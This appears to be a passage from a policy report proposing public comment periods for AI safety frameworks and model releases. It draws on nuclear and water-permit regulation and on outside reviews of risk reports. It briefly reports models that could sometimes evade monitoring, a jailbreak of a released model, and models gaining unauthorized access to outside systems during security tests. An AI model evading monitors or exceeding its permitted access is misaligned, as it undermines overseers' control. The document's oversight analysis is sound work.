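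Another objection is that a permanently open docket will keep filling up. This hasn't happened at the NRC, whose *2.206 Petition Documents* page listed only two petitions under consideration in July 2025. But an AI docket could draw more filings, because far more people use AI models than have detailed evidence about a nuclear plant. Some NRC staff also told the Inspector General's auditors that they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition.

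If an AI company received 100 substantial comments every quarter and spent 150 hours on each, it would need about 29 full-time staff. A leading developer could afford that, but a small one might not be able to. Most comments would probably take much less time, especially if the company answered duplicates together, used AI tools to sort them, and required some evidence before accepting a comment for a full answer. The company should publish its reasons for rejecting comments, because a company short of staff would be tempted to reject the difficult ones.

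Some old comments will stop applying, for example because the company has replaced the safeguard they criticised or retired the last model with the flaw. The company should be able to close a comment on the docket once no affected version remains in service and a test shows that the current models don't share the problem. But criticism of a test applies for as long as the company uses that test.

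Open-weight models need their own closing rule, because downloaded copies never go out of service. The developer could close a comment about a flaw after attaching a permanent warning to the download page and showing that the next model doesn't have the flaw.

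## Comment on safety frameworks instead of individual models

When a developer keeps a docket open and carries old comments forward to each new model, its work grows with every release. It could avoid most of this work by taking comments on its safety framework instead, since the same tests, risk levels and safeguards apply to all its models. The developer would then check each new model against the framework and release it without another round of comment.

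### One procedure for many models

The company would publish a draft of a new or revised framework and explain its reasons. It could use the full 120-day procedure, because no finished model would be held up. After adopting the final text, it would publish a short record with each new model, listing every requirement, the evidence and the result.

Anthropic released seven of the models in the table of releases after it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Taking comment on the rewritten policy would have required one procedure, instead of one for each of the seven models. If each of the seven companies in Segreto's count took comment on its framework once a year, outside experts would face about two open 120-day procedures at any time, compared with about 15 if the companies took comment on every flagship release.

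People can argue that a safety framework's threshold is too high without access to an unreleased model, and before anyone knows how the next model will score. Once a company has a launch date, it has a reason to prefer whichever reading of its rules allows the release.

Some decisions appear only in the framework, so comments on individual models would never address them. GovAI recounts that the original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. People could reasonably disagree about that, and Anthropic's choice affects every model it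 has released since.

An earlier revision shows how little time outsiders may get. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that protects the weights of its more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. Critics had about a week to dispute that reasoning before the launch, though they might not have changed the outcome. Under a 120-day procedure, Anthropic would have had to propose the change by 22 January to keep the same launch date.

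### How often companies revise their frameworks

Commenting on frameworks saves time only if they change more slowly than models. The table lists every version of Anthropic's policy up to July 2026, and the early versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks.

| Developer | Versions | Days between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sep 2023, Oct 2024, Mar 2025, May 2025, Feb 2026, 2 Apr 2026, 29 Apr 2026, May 2026, Jul 2026 | 392, 167, 44, 286, 37, 27, 27, 43 |
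| Google DeepMind (first three) | May 2024, Feb 2025, Sep 2025 | 263, 230 |
| OpenAI (first two) | Dec 2023, Apr 2025 | 484 |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI fit the argument well, but Anthropic doesn't, at least on a simple count. The median interval between versions of its safety framework is about 44 days, almost the same as the median of 45 days between its model releases. Counting only full rewrites of the framework gives intervals of 392 and 497 days.

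Counting only the full rewrites leaves out smaller revisions that changed important rules. The May 2026 version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the July version revised the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic had opened a 60-day comment window when the February rewrite took effect, the window would have closed on 25 April, after one more revision. Answers to the comments would have been due on 24 June, after a total of three.

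Anthropic revises its policy this often partly because the process is easy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. A company that had to take public comments first would probably save up its changes and propose them together.

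A company should be able to adopt clarifications and stricter requirements at once, and take comments only before it moves a threshold or loosens a requirement. Under this rule, Anthropic's late April revision, which let the Trust request outside reviews, could have taken effect immediately, but the threshold changes of May and July would have needed comment. If Anthropic had proposed them together on 8 July, it could have adopted them on 5 November. In the meantime it would have released Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 under wording it already considered flawed. It could have limited the harm by publishing each model's result under both the old and the proposed wording.

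Someone would have to decide what counts as a clarification. Anthropic described its changes of 2 April as mostly clarifications, but added in its changelog that the new definition of the automated-research threshold involved "some substantive changes". The safest rule is to treat any edit to a threshold as substantive.

### Consultations on the rules for AI models

The largest consultation of this kind produced the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds. Its safety chapter sets out what a signatory's framework must contain.

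| Text open for comment | Comment window | Length | Next text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General consultation, before any draft | 30 Jul to 18 Sep 2024 | 50 days | 57 days later |
| First draft | 14 to 28 Nov 2024 | 14 days | 21 days later |
| Second draft | 19 Dec 2024 to 15 Jan 2025 | 27 days | 55 days later |
| Third draft | 11 to 30 Mar 2025 | 19 days | 102 days later |

The dates of the opening consultation, the first draft and the third draft come from the European Commission's announcements, and the date of the second draft comes from its timeline. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the general consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

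Each draft was open for comment for less than 30 days, but together they were open for 60. Commenters could see how the experts had changed the text and then object again, which a single 60-day window doesn't allow. However, only registered participants and observers could comment on the drafts, and the experts replied mainly by revising the text, so a participant whose suggestion was dropped might never learn why.

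The process also ran late. Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the third draft had been due in the week of 17 February and the final version on 2 May. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, 345 days after the consultation began. A model held back that long would have fallen far behind its competitors, but a code that applies to every later model can still be useful after a ten-week delay.

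OpenAI has asked for public comment on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec is separate from OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, but both apply to successive models. When OpenAI published the first version on 8 May 2024, it accepted feedback from anyone for two weeks. The next version followed in February 2025, about nine months after the comment period closed. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company used feedback on the first version and had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

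OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI compared their views on how models should behave with the Model Spec, found that they mostly agreed with it, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. A survey reaches people who would never write a comment. But the company chooses the questions, so respondents who think it has overlooked a danger may have no way to say so. Surveys suit questions of taste and values better than technical thresholds, where one well-informed objection can matter more than what most respondents think.

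Microsoft came closest to notice and comment. On 14 September 2026, after five to six months of writing, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft prohibits the models from assisting cyberattacks or resisting shutdown, and users can't override those limits. The consultation lasted six weeks, and Microsoft plans to use the revised code to guide model development from 2027, according to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026).

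The six-week comment period ran from 14 September to 26 October, leaving Microsoft 67 days before the start of 2027 to consider the comments. The timetable is therefore close to the 120-day procedure, and it did not delay any model's release. Microsoft has said that it will take the feedback into account, which is weaker than promising to publish a reasoned answer to each significant objection.

### What California and New York require

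California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from internal use. It must also explain how the company decides when a modified model needs a new report.

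The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach, with the same annual review and the same 30 days for publishing a material change. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires a company to show anyone a draft, take comments or answer them, so the public may first see a change after it has taken effect. Two of Anthropic's revisions in 2026 came only 27 days after the previous version. A company revising that often could lawfully replace a version before it had to publish it, though Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point.

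Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. They list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. That choice would be a good subject for public comment because a single answer would apply to every company. The level of detail matters because a vague framework is easy to follow, so a penalty for breaking it means little.

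These laws make comments on safety frameworks more valuable than they were when the frameworks were purely voluntary. If commenters persuade a company to add a specific test, the company has to run that test until it changes the framework again. A state could give comments more weight with a short amendment requiring companies to publish material changes 60 days before they take effect and to answer significant comments. The amendment would need an exception for changes that make a framework stricter.

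### Approving a reactor design once

American nuclear regulation already separates a general decision from the individual decisions that rely on it. Since 1989, Part 52 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules has let the agency certify a standard reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The certification is a regulation, so the NRC takes public comment on it. A certification lasts at least 15 years.

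A power company can then apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant that uses the certified design. The NRC treats the design questions as settled in that proceeding, but opponents can still challenge matters specific to the plant, such as its site, emergency plans and environmental effects. The NRC can change a certified design only on limited grounds, such as when it needs the change to protect the public adequately.

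Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor went through this process. The NRC certified the design in January 2006, but Westinghouse then changed it. In February 2011 the agency proposed an amended certification and took comments for 75 days. The Fukushima accident happened about two weeks into the comment period. The NRC published the amended certification on 30 December 2011 and licensed two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia six weeks later. It later licensed the same design at four other sites, where people did not have to argue about the reactor's basic safety again.

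The public gets another opportunity near the end of construction. A combined licence lists inspections and tests, and the result each must produce. The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before the operator plans to load fuel, and people whose interests the plant may affect have 60 days to request a hearing. They must present initial evidence that the plant does not or will not meet one of the required results, and explain how this would endanger the public. They can't use the hearing to reopen the design.

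An AI safety framework is a weaker basis for skipping later comment than a certified reactor design is. Two AP1000 reactors are nearly identical, but two models under the same framework may have different training data, abilities and faults. The framework sets how a model is judged but doesn't establish how that model will behave. The final stage of the nuclear process transfers better to AI, because it lets the public show that a particular plant breaks a rule without reopening debate on the rule.

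### General permits and the 2003 ruling

Water regulators use a similar method for much larger numbers of applicants. Under the Clean Water Act, a town whose storm drains empty into a river may need a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency or a state can write one general permit for a class of dischargers instead of thousands of separate permits. The regulator publishes a draft and takes comments for at least 30 days. Each discharger then joins by filing a notice of intent, often little more than a form in which it promises to follow the permit.

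In 1999 the EPA extended this system to the storm drains of smaller towns. The law required these towns to reduce pollution "to the maximum extent practicable". The EPA named six subjects that each town's plan had to cover, including illegal connections to the drains and runoff from building sites. Each town chose its own measures and goals and described them in its notice. The rule didn't require a regulator to review the notice before the town began relying on it.

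The Environmental Defense Center, a Californian environmental group, and others challenged the rule. In *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court agreed with them on two points. First, because nobody had to review the notices, a town could adopt measures that fell short of the legal standard, and the EPA would have no way to ensure that its permit system met the law. Second, the notices had to be open to the public and to public hearings. The Act gives the public those rights over permit applications, and the notices were equivalent to applications because the general permit set out a broad duty and each town's notice described what the town would do to meet it.

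Judge Richard Tallman dissented in part and would have deferred to the EPA. The court did not object to general permits as such, or to routine notices that only sign a discharger up to fixed rules. In 2005, the Seventh Circuit accepted the EPA's view that building sites could join a general permit without a public hearing on each notice.

The EPA took until December 2016 to change its rule in response. Regulators can now choose between two kinds of general permit for small storm-drain systems. A comprehensive permit contains every requirement in clear, specific and measurable terms, so the town's notice adds no new requirements and needs no separate comment. With a two-step permit, the regulator first issues the general terms. It then reviews each town's proposed measures, takes public comment on the additional terms for that town, and makes them binding.

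The ruling concerns one statute and places no duty on AI companies, but they can use its reasoning as a practical test. If a framework already specifies the tests, the passing results and the safeguards, a company can apply it to a new model without asking the public again. If the company chooses any of these after the comment period on the framework closes, the public has not had a chance to object to that choice.

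By this test, current frameworks leave much undecided. For several kinds of catastrophic risk, Anthropic recommends in its policy that a developer make "a strong argument" that its systems are safe. The company says it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The system card or risk report supplies much of that detail later, as the towns' notices did.

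### Whether this model meets the framework

People who object to a release usually dispute a fact about the model. The jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised the question of whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Even a perfect consultation on either company's framework would have closed long before anyone could discuss these problems.

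Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows what comment on a text can and can't help with. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if the speed of AI progress had doubled, or if it expected the speed to double, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Anthropic compares that speed with both the speed it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained speed it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

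Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power. Two such years would give 9 × 9, so the increase would have to be about 81-fold in a single year to count as double.

Comments can improve this definition, and a few already have. After the February 2026 rewrite, readers questioned passages including one that could have meant doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress. The difference matters because doubling research effort may produce much less than double the progress.

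The July revision settled a harder question without public comment. Suppose other sources of progress slowed so much that the field would move at a third of its usual speed without AI systems doing research, but their work kept it at the usual speed. AI would then have tripled the speed of progress, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall speed would not have risen and the old trend might simply continue. A critic could reply that a company so dependent on AI research already needs the stronger safeguards, since a misaligned model would have many chances to interfere with its successors. A comment period on the framework could bring out disagreements like this one.

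Even with a fixed definition, someone has to measure progress. Suppose a company estimates last year's improvement at 60-fold, with a plausible range from 40 to 90. By Anthropic's baseline, a 60-fold improvement is about 1.9 years' progress in one year, which is just below the threshold, but the top of the range is above it. Only the company has the data to narrow the range. Commenters who agreed with the whole framework could still disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

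In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on those assessments alone.

More precise thresholds would move some of this judgment into the text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, includes a sample threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. People could comment on the eight-hour figure, the success rate and the choice of challenges, and testers could then apply the resulting threshold to any number of models.

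But a fixed test can become outdated. Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. A company could solve this by keeping the threshold in the framework and listing the tests in an annex. It could add a harder test to the annex at any time, but would have to take comments before removing a test or making one easier.

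For the judgments that remain, a company could copy the NRC's final hearing. Anyone would have perhaps 30 days after a release to show that the model failed a specific requirement. If the framework required safeguards to work in every language the product supports, a researcher with a repeatable jailbreak in Portuguese would have a valid challenge. Someone who thought the requirement itself was too weak would have to wait for the next revision of the framework. This would preserve most of the time saved, because the company would not have to answer general criticism of every model.

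Such a challenge would rarely work for the automated-research threshold, because outsiders don't have the evidence. An independent reviewer with access to it would have to check instead. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers receive a largely unredacted risk report and are asked to publish their commentary within 30 days. The review is compulsory only if the Trust requests it, or if the company has concluded that a model crosses the threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. If Anthropic wrongly decided that a model fell just short, it would have no duty to have anyone check that decision unless the Trust requested a review. Commenters on the framework could ask for a lower trigger, such as 27-fold progress in a year, which is one and a half times the baseline speed.

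## How long useful comment and a proper answer take

METR (2026) published four reviews of Anthropic's documents between March and November. The fastest took 29 days, just within the 30 days that Anthropic's policy asks of outside reviewers. Another took 63 days, and the remaining two came out 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published the document under review.

The time needed for useful comments and proper answers largely determines whether a company can take comments before a release or only after it. Commenters need time to read and test, someone has to sort and answer their comments, and the company has to revise its decision.

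### Reading and testing

For the first two reviews, the table counts days from when METR received the material, and for the other two, from when Anthropic published its August risk report.

| Subject of the review | Day 0 | First written objections sent to Anthropic | Review published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 Feb 2026 | Day 14 | Day 29 |
| Automated research, February report | 6 Mar 2026 | Day 19 | Day 63 |
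| Misalignment, August report | 14 Aug 2026 | | Day 67 |
| Automated research, August report | 14 Aug 2026 | | Day 83 |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has the most detailed timeline. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the risk report six days after releasing Opus 4.6. The reviewers could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the draft, and they asked about more than two dozen points. After two weeks they sent Anthropic a draft review.

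Two weeks gave the reviewers enough time to find weak reasoning. For example, they objected that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. Some of the testing took longer. METR had preliminary results suggesting that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring when its reasoning was turned off. By 4 March, 27 days after the release of Opus 4.6, METR had not yet run those tests on it and had to infer the likely result from the tests on Opus 4.5.

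These reviewers had already reviewed an earlier sabotage report from Anthropic and measured the abilities of several Claude models, so someone new to the subject would probably need longer to reach the same objections.

The review of the February report took twice as long, although it covered only one section. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had a list of disagreements by day 19, a draft by day 39 and final versions by day 52. Workload may explain some of the extra time. In the second week of March, the sabotage review was still awaiting publication, and METR was in the middle of a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The elapsed days therefore probably overstate the work each review needed, but a comment procedure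 would depend on the same few busy people.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August report and is based only on Anthropic's internal version. The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but made no redactions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the report's 15 July cut-off. Anthropic released three more models during those 97 days.

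A second team had much more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave the team a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. The team also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This warning came 113 days after the cut-off, and readers could not fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

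Reviewers could save some of this time by starting earlier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Evaluators who already worked there could investigate a model before the developer finished writing about it. This would help a few chosen reviewers but not the wider public.

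Some useful reading takes only a day. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, appeared the day after the 186-page report it discusses. It pointed out that Anthropic now rated the risk of misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and that the company had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier. Anthropic had disclosed both facts, so the blogger only had to find them. Judging whether the evidence supports the new rating takes longer. Attacks on a model can also be quick, as the Fable 5 jailbreak showed.

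### Whether longer windows bring better comments

US agencies have taken public comments for decades, but researchers have mostly studied who comments and whether agencies listen. They have written little about whether people would write better comments on the same proposal in 60 days than in 30. Simply comparing short comment periods with long ones would be misleading, because agencies have reason to allow more time for complicated proposals, which would attract more detailed comments anyway. A rush of comments in the last week doesn't show how long people needed either, because they may have timed their work to the deadline.

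Comment periods at the EPA typically last 30 to 90 days, according to EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*. A 2011 report commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended against a compulsory minimum comment period. In *How Long Is Long Enough?*, Layne (2025) accepts that flexibility is usually beneficial but warns that it lets agencies use procedures that don't meaningfully engage the public.

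Research on who comments offers indirect evidence of how long useful comment takes. The Center for Progressive Reform analysed all 52,715 comments on five climate and energy rules from the Biden administration, and found a wide gap between experienced organisations and individuals. *Public Pressure*, a study of letter-writing campaigns, traces more than 80 percent of public comments to campaigns by 100 organisations. A longer comment period gives such organisations time to read a proposal, agree on a position and contact their supporters, but it does less for people who can't follow the technical argument. Filing became much easier when agencies moved comment online, but most proposals still attracted few comments from ordinary citizens because the proposals were as hard to understand as before.

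Companies can reduce the time commenters need by writing better documents. Hester Peirce, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Rat Farms and Rule Comments* (2021) that people can make more helpful suggestions when an agency says exactly what it would change, asks specific questions and sets out its assumptions and data. An AI company could begin a 186-page report with the ten claims its decision rests on, the evidence for each, and the questions it finds hardest. A specialist in one subject could then start on the first day without reading the whole report.

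### Sorting and answering

Sorting takes little time when most comments are copies. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* covers about 1,000 campaigns aimed at EPA rules between 2012 and 2016, in which the average comment was 223 words. The EPA responded to most of the campaigns, but they did not change the substance of the final rules. But *Policy Influence* notes that studies of small numbers of policies suggest large-scale participation may prolong the process.

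Agencies seem less willing to act on comments that take more work to address. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that requests to clarify a rule's wording led to changes more than half the time, while substantive comments did so significantly less often. An AI company could likewise answer a large share of its comments within days by correcting unclear sentences. An objection that a test was too easy would take longer to answer properly, because the company might have to run a harder one.

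For the European Union's Code of Practice, which drew a few hundred technical submissions, the median wait between the end of a comment round and the next text was 56 days. Answering each commenter would have taken longer. The second draft drew slightly fewer comments than the first but took more than twice as long to revise, so the number of submissions doesn't explain why some rounds were slower. Formal rulemaking can be much slower. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed more than seven months after comments closed to finish the amended AP1000 certification.

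The 120-day procedure allows 60 days for answers, which is realistic if a company receives a few hundred serious comments and works on them promptly. Thirty days might be enough to answer a few expert reviews, but would probably be too short for a full public docket.

### Revising the decision

Anthropic received METR's draft sabotage review on 25 February and returned a revised document six days later. The next day, METR submitted an updated review with two significant objections and six minor ones removed. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic's main argument focused on misalignment caused by reinforcement learning, though earlier stages of training might also cause it.

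Most of these changes were to the argument, so Anthropic could make them quickly. METR also recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10 percent of its use to nearly all of it, which would probably take a company more than six days.

Even small corrections can take a long time. In the February risk report, Anthropic said that none of the 16 surveyed employees believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) published this finding on 8 May, 63 days after the review began and 22 days after the release of Opus 4.7. At that point, it still expected Anthropic to correct the sentence in a later version.

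Congress took seven weeks to revise a much longer document, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published in early June 2026. On 23 July, its sponsors introduced the part on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act. The changes included a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and coverage of developers with no revenue. An outside analyst had criticized the draft for leaving out those developers, in a long critique published two days before the bill was introduced. The sponsors had already made this change by then, so they had either noticed the problem themselves or heard about it from someone else.

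The case shows that a small team can read suggestions and rewrite a complicated text within 49 days. But the sponsors didn't have to publish replies. They also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, and supporters of those protections had no record of comments and replies that explained why. A company that wanted to work this fast and still give reasons could publish a table of the main objections, with a sentence or two on each.

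Many companies may not respond at all. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard under companies' own frameworks.

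Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86 percent) of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company publicly linked to the finding. The researchers documented some government policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one involved binding action.

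The 86 percent figure may include findings that companies fixed quietly or had good reasons to reject, since neither would count as a response. The Belfer Center also measured only whether companies responded, not how fast. Still, evaluators who publish a serious finding usually can't tell whether it changed anything. A deadline for companies to answer would help with that, but a longer comment window would not.

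### What AI can speed up

An AI model can read a 319-page system card in minutes, compare it with the previous one and look for inconsistent numbers. A commenter with a good AI tool could have found part of the survey problem on the first day by comparing two public documents. Anthropic had disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that five of the 16 employees at first gave answers suggesting that the model might meet the threshold, while the risk report said that none believed it did. The public documents would not have revealed the missing answer, which METR learned about only from Anthropic.

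Companies already use AI to criticise their own safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This may catch errors early, but Claude is reviewing its own developer's case and may share blind spots with the Claude models being assessed. In the sabotage review, METR recommended using several different AI models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying the results. Commenters could likewise run a document through models from two or three companies.

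Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how AI can help review a large amount of evidence, and how it can fail. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 of them, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

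The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic published the results 41 days after its original announcement. People could not have read 9.2 million transcripts even in many years. But the first search had looked complete until the company prepared evidence for an outsider.

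Agencies and companies face a similar risk if they use AI to sort comments. A model can group thousands of differently worded comments by the point they make, then draft an answer to each group. But it may group an original objection with a common one that sounds similar, leaving the original objection unanswered. Staff should therefore read a random sample from each group and every comment that contains new test results. It is still unclear how much time this would save on a real docket.

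AI also makes comments easier to produce. An organisation that once sent 10,000 copies of one letter can now make every copy different, so software that looks for matching text will no longer group them. Totals are already unreliable even without AI. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (July 2026) described a test on Regulations.gov, the federal comment site. The testers sent one comment on a proposal that had received 310, and entered 999,999 as the number of people or groups it represented. The next day, the site showed more than a million comments for the proposal.

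The company can handle a large number of comments if it answers duplicates together. Invented evidence is a worse problem, because an AI-written comment might include convincing logs from a test that never took place, and staff could spend days trying to repeat it. If commenters had to give the exact model version, prompts and settings, the company could rerun most simple tests automatically. This checking may take up some of the time AI saves on reading and sorting, and AI won't much shorten experiments that need human volunteers.

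### Windows for specialists and for the public

For specialists commenting on documents, 30 days is the best-supported length. METR took 14 and 19 days to write objections, with access to private information and company staff it could question. A team that already knows the company's earlier reports could therefore just about manage with the 15-day window in the one-month schedule for comment before release. That window would exclude many other qualified people, especially those whose jobs leave them only evenings to read. However, the METR reviews are a small sample from one organisation, and all concern one company.

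Some specialists will need longer than 30 days to finish an experiment. They could describe the test by the deadline and say when they expect results, so the company knows which of its claims is in doubt. The August reviews suggest that a thorough investigation with access to internal data may take two or three months, so it should happen after release or on its own regular schedule.

The evidence doesn't support any particular length of comment period for the general public. Sixty days is a sensible starting point because it is customary and gives organisations time to consult their members, but no good study shows that it brings better comments than 30 days. The docket would still have to stay open for flaws that users find months later.

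A company could open both comment windows on the same day and begin answering specialists after 30 days, while the public still had another month to comment. If it allowed 30 days for each set of answers, specialists would hear back by day 60 and everyone else by day 90. The company might need longer for the public answers if it received hundreds of serious comments.

### A trial of three window lengths

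A trial could compare windows of 14, 30 and 60 days by giving different people different deadlines for the same document. Counting the comments that had arrived by day 14 of a single 60-day window would not work, because people with 60 days have little reason to finish in 14.

Suppose researchers recruit 60 specialists and choose six new risk reports or system cards from at least three companies. Two documents open for review in each of three rounds, and every specialist reviews one document per round. Each specialist gets deadlines of 14, 30 and 60 days, one per round, in random order. Every document then has 10 reviewers at each deadline, and differences in individual skill largely cancel out.

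The organisers would keep all submissions private until day 60, so people with longer deadlines could not copy from those who had finished. Everyone would receive the same fee and record the hours they worked. Half would use a standard set of AI tools and the other half would agree not to use any, which would also show whether AI shortens the work.

Two trained readers who did not know the deadlines would then divide the submissions into individual points. A point would count as substantive if it named a specific claim, test or safeguard and gave a reason or evidence that, if correct, would require the company to change it. The same objection in different words would count only once for each document and deadline. A separate panel would identify the points serious enough to affect the release.

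Suppose the 14-day groups found 40 distinct points across the six documents, the 30-day groups 57 and the 60-day groups 60. The 30-day groups would have found 95 percent as many points as the 60-day groups, so the extra month would be hard to justify unless it produced most of the serious points. If the totals were 40, 45 and 80 instead, the 30-day groups would have found only about 56 percent as many. The organisers should decide how they will choose a window before they start. For example, they could choose the shortest window that finds at least 90 percent as many points as the longest and no fewer serious ones.

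Companies would need a separate trial for the general public, with several hundred ordinary users and some community organisations. Each organisation should get a single deadline per document because its members will talk to one another. Recruits would know about the document from the first day, while many real commenters hear about a docket only after it opens. Companies could ask people who comment on real dockets when they first heard about them, and add the typical delay to the comment window.

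The companies should answer every distinct point and record how many days each answer took, including the time for any new test. Three 60-day rounds would last about six months, plus time for the last answers. Most of the models would have successors by then, but companies could use the results to set comment windows for the next models.

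## Which changes to a model should reopen comment

People comment on a particular model, but the company may change that model before the comment window closes. Any procedure tied to a model therefore needs a rule for when an update has made that model a different one. The rule should identify material changes, meaning those large enough that nobody should rely on the earlier safety finding without a fresh review. Companies will spend months taking comments on trivial edits if the rule is too strict, but if it is too loose, a company could replace most of what commenters examined and still rely on its answers to them.

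### What companies change after release

A chatbot consists of more than a set of weights, and its developer can change each part separately.

| Kind of change | What it does | Do companies normally announce it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Replaces the model, usually under a new name | Yes, often with a system card |
| Further training | Adjusts the existing weights, for example to alter the model's tone | Sometimes, in brief release notes |
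| System prompt | Edits the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | Rarely, though Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps |
| Safeguards | Adjusts the filters and monitoring around the model | After a public incident, but seldom otherwise |
| Tools | Lets the model browse the web, run code or act in other software | Yes, usually as a new feature |
| Computation per answer | Lets the model reason for longer before it replies | Usually, if users can choose the setting |

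A silent update is a change that a company makes to a released model or its safeguards without telling users at the time. Companies sometimes have good reasons for not telling them. Describing every adjustment to a filter would help attackers get around it, and people in an A/B test might behave differently if they knew which version they had. But during such a test, two people who use the same product on the same day may unknowingly comment on different models.

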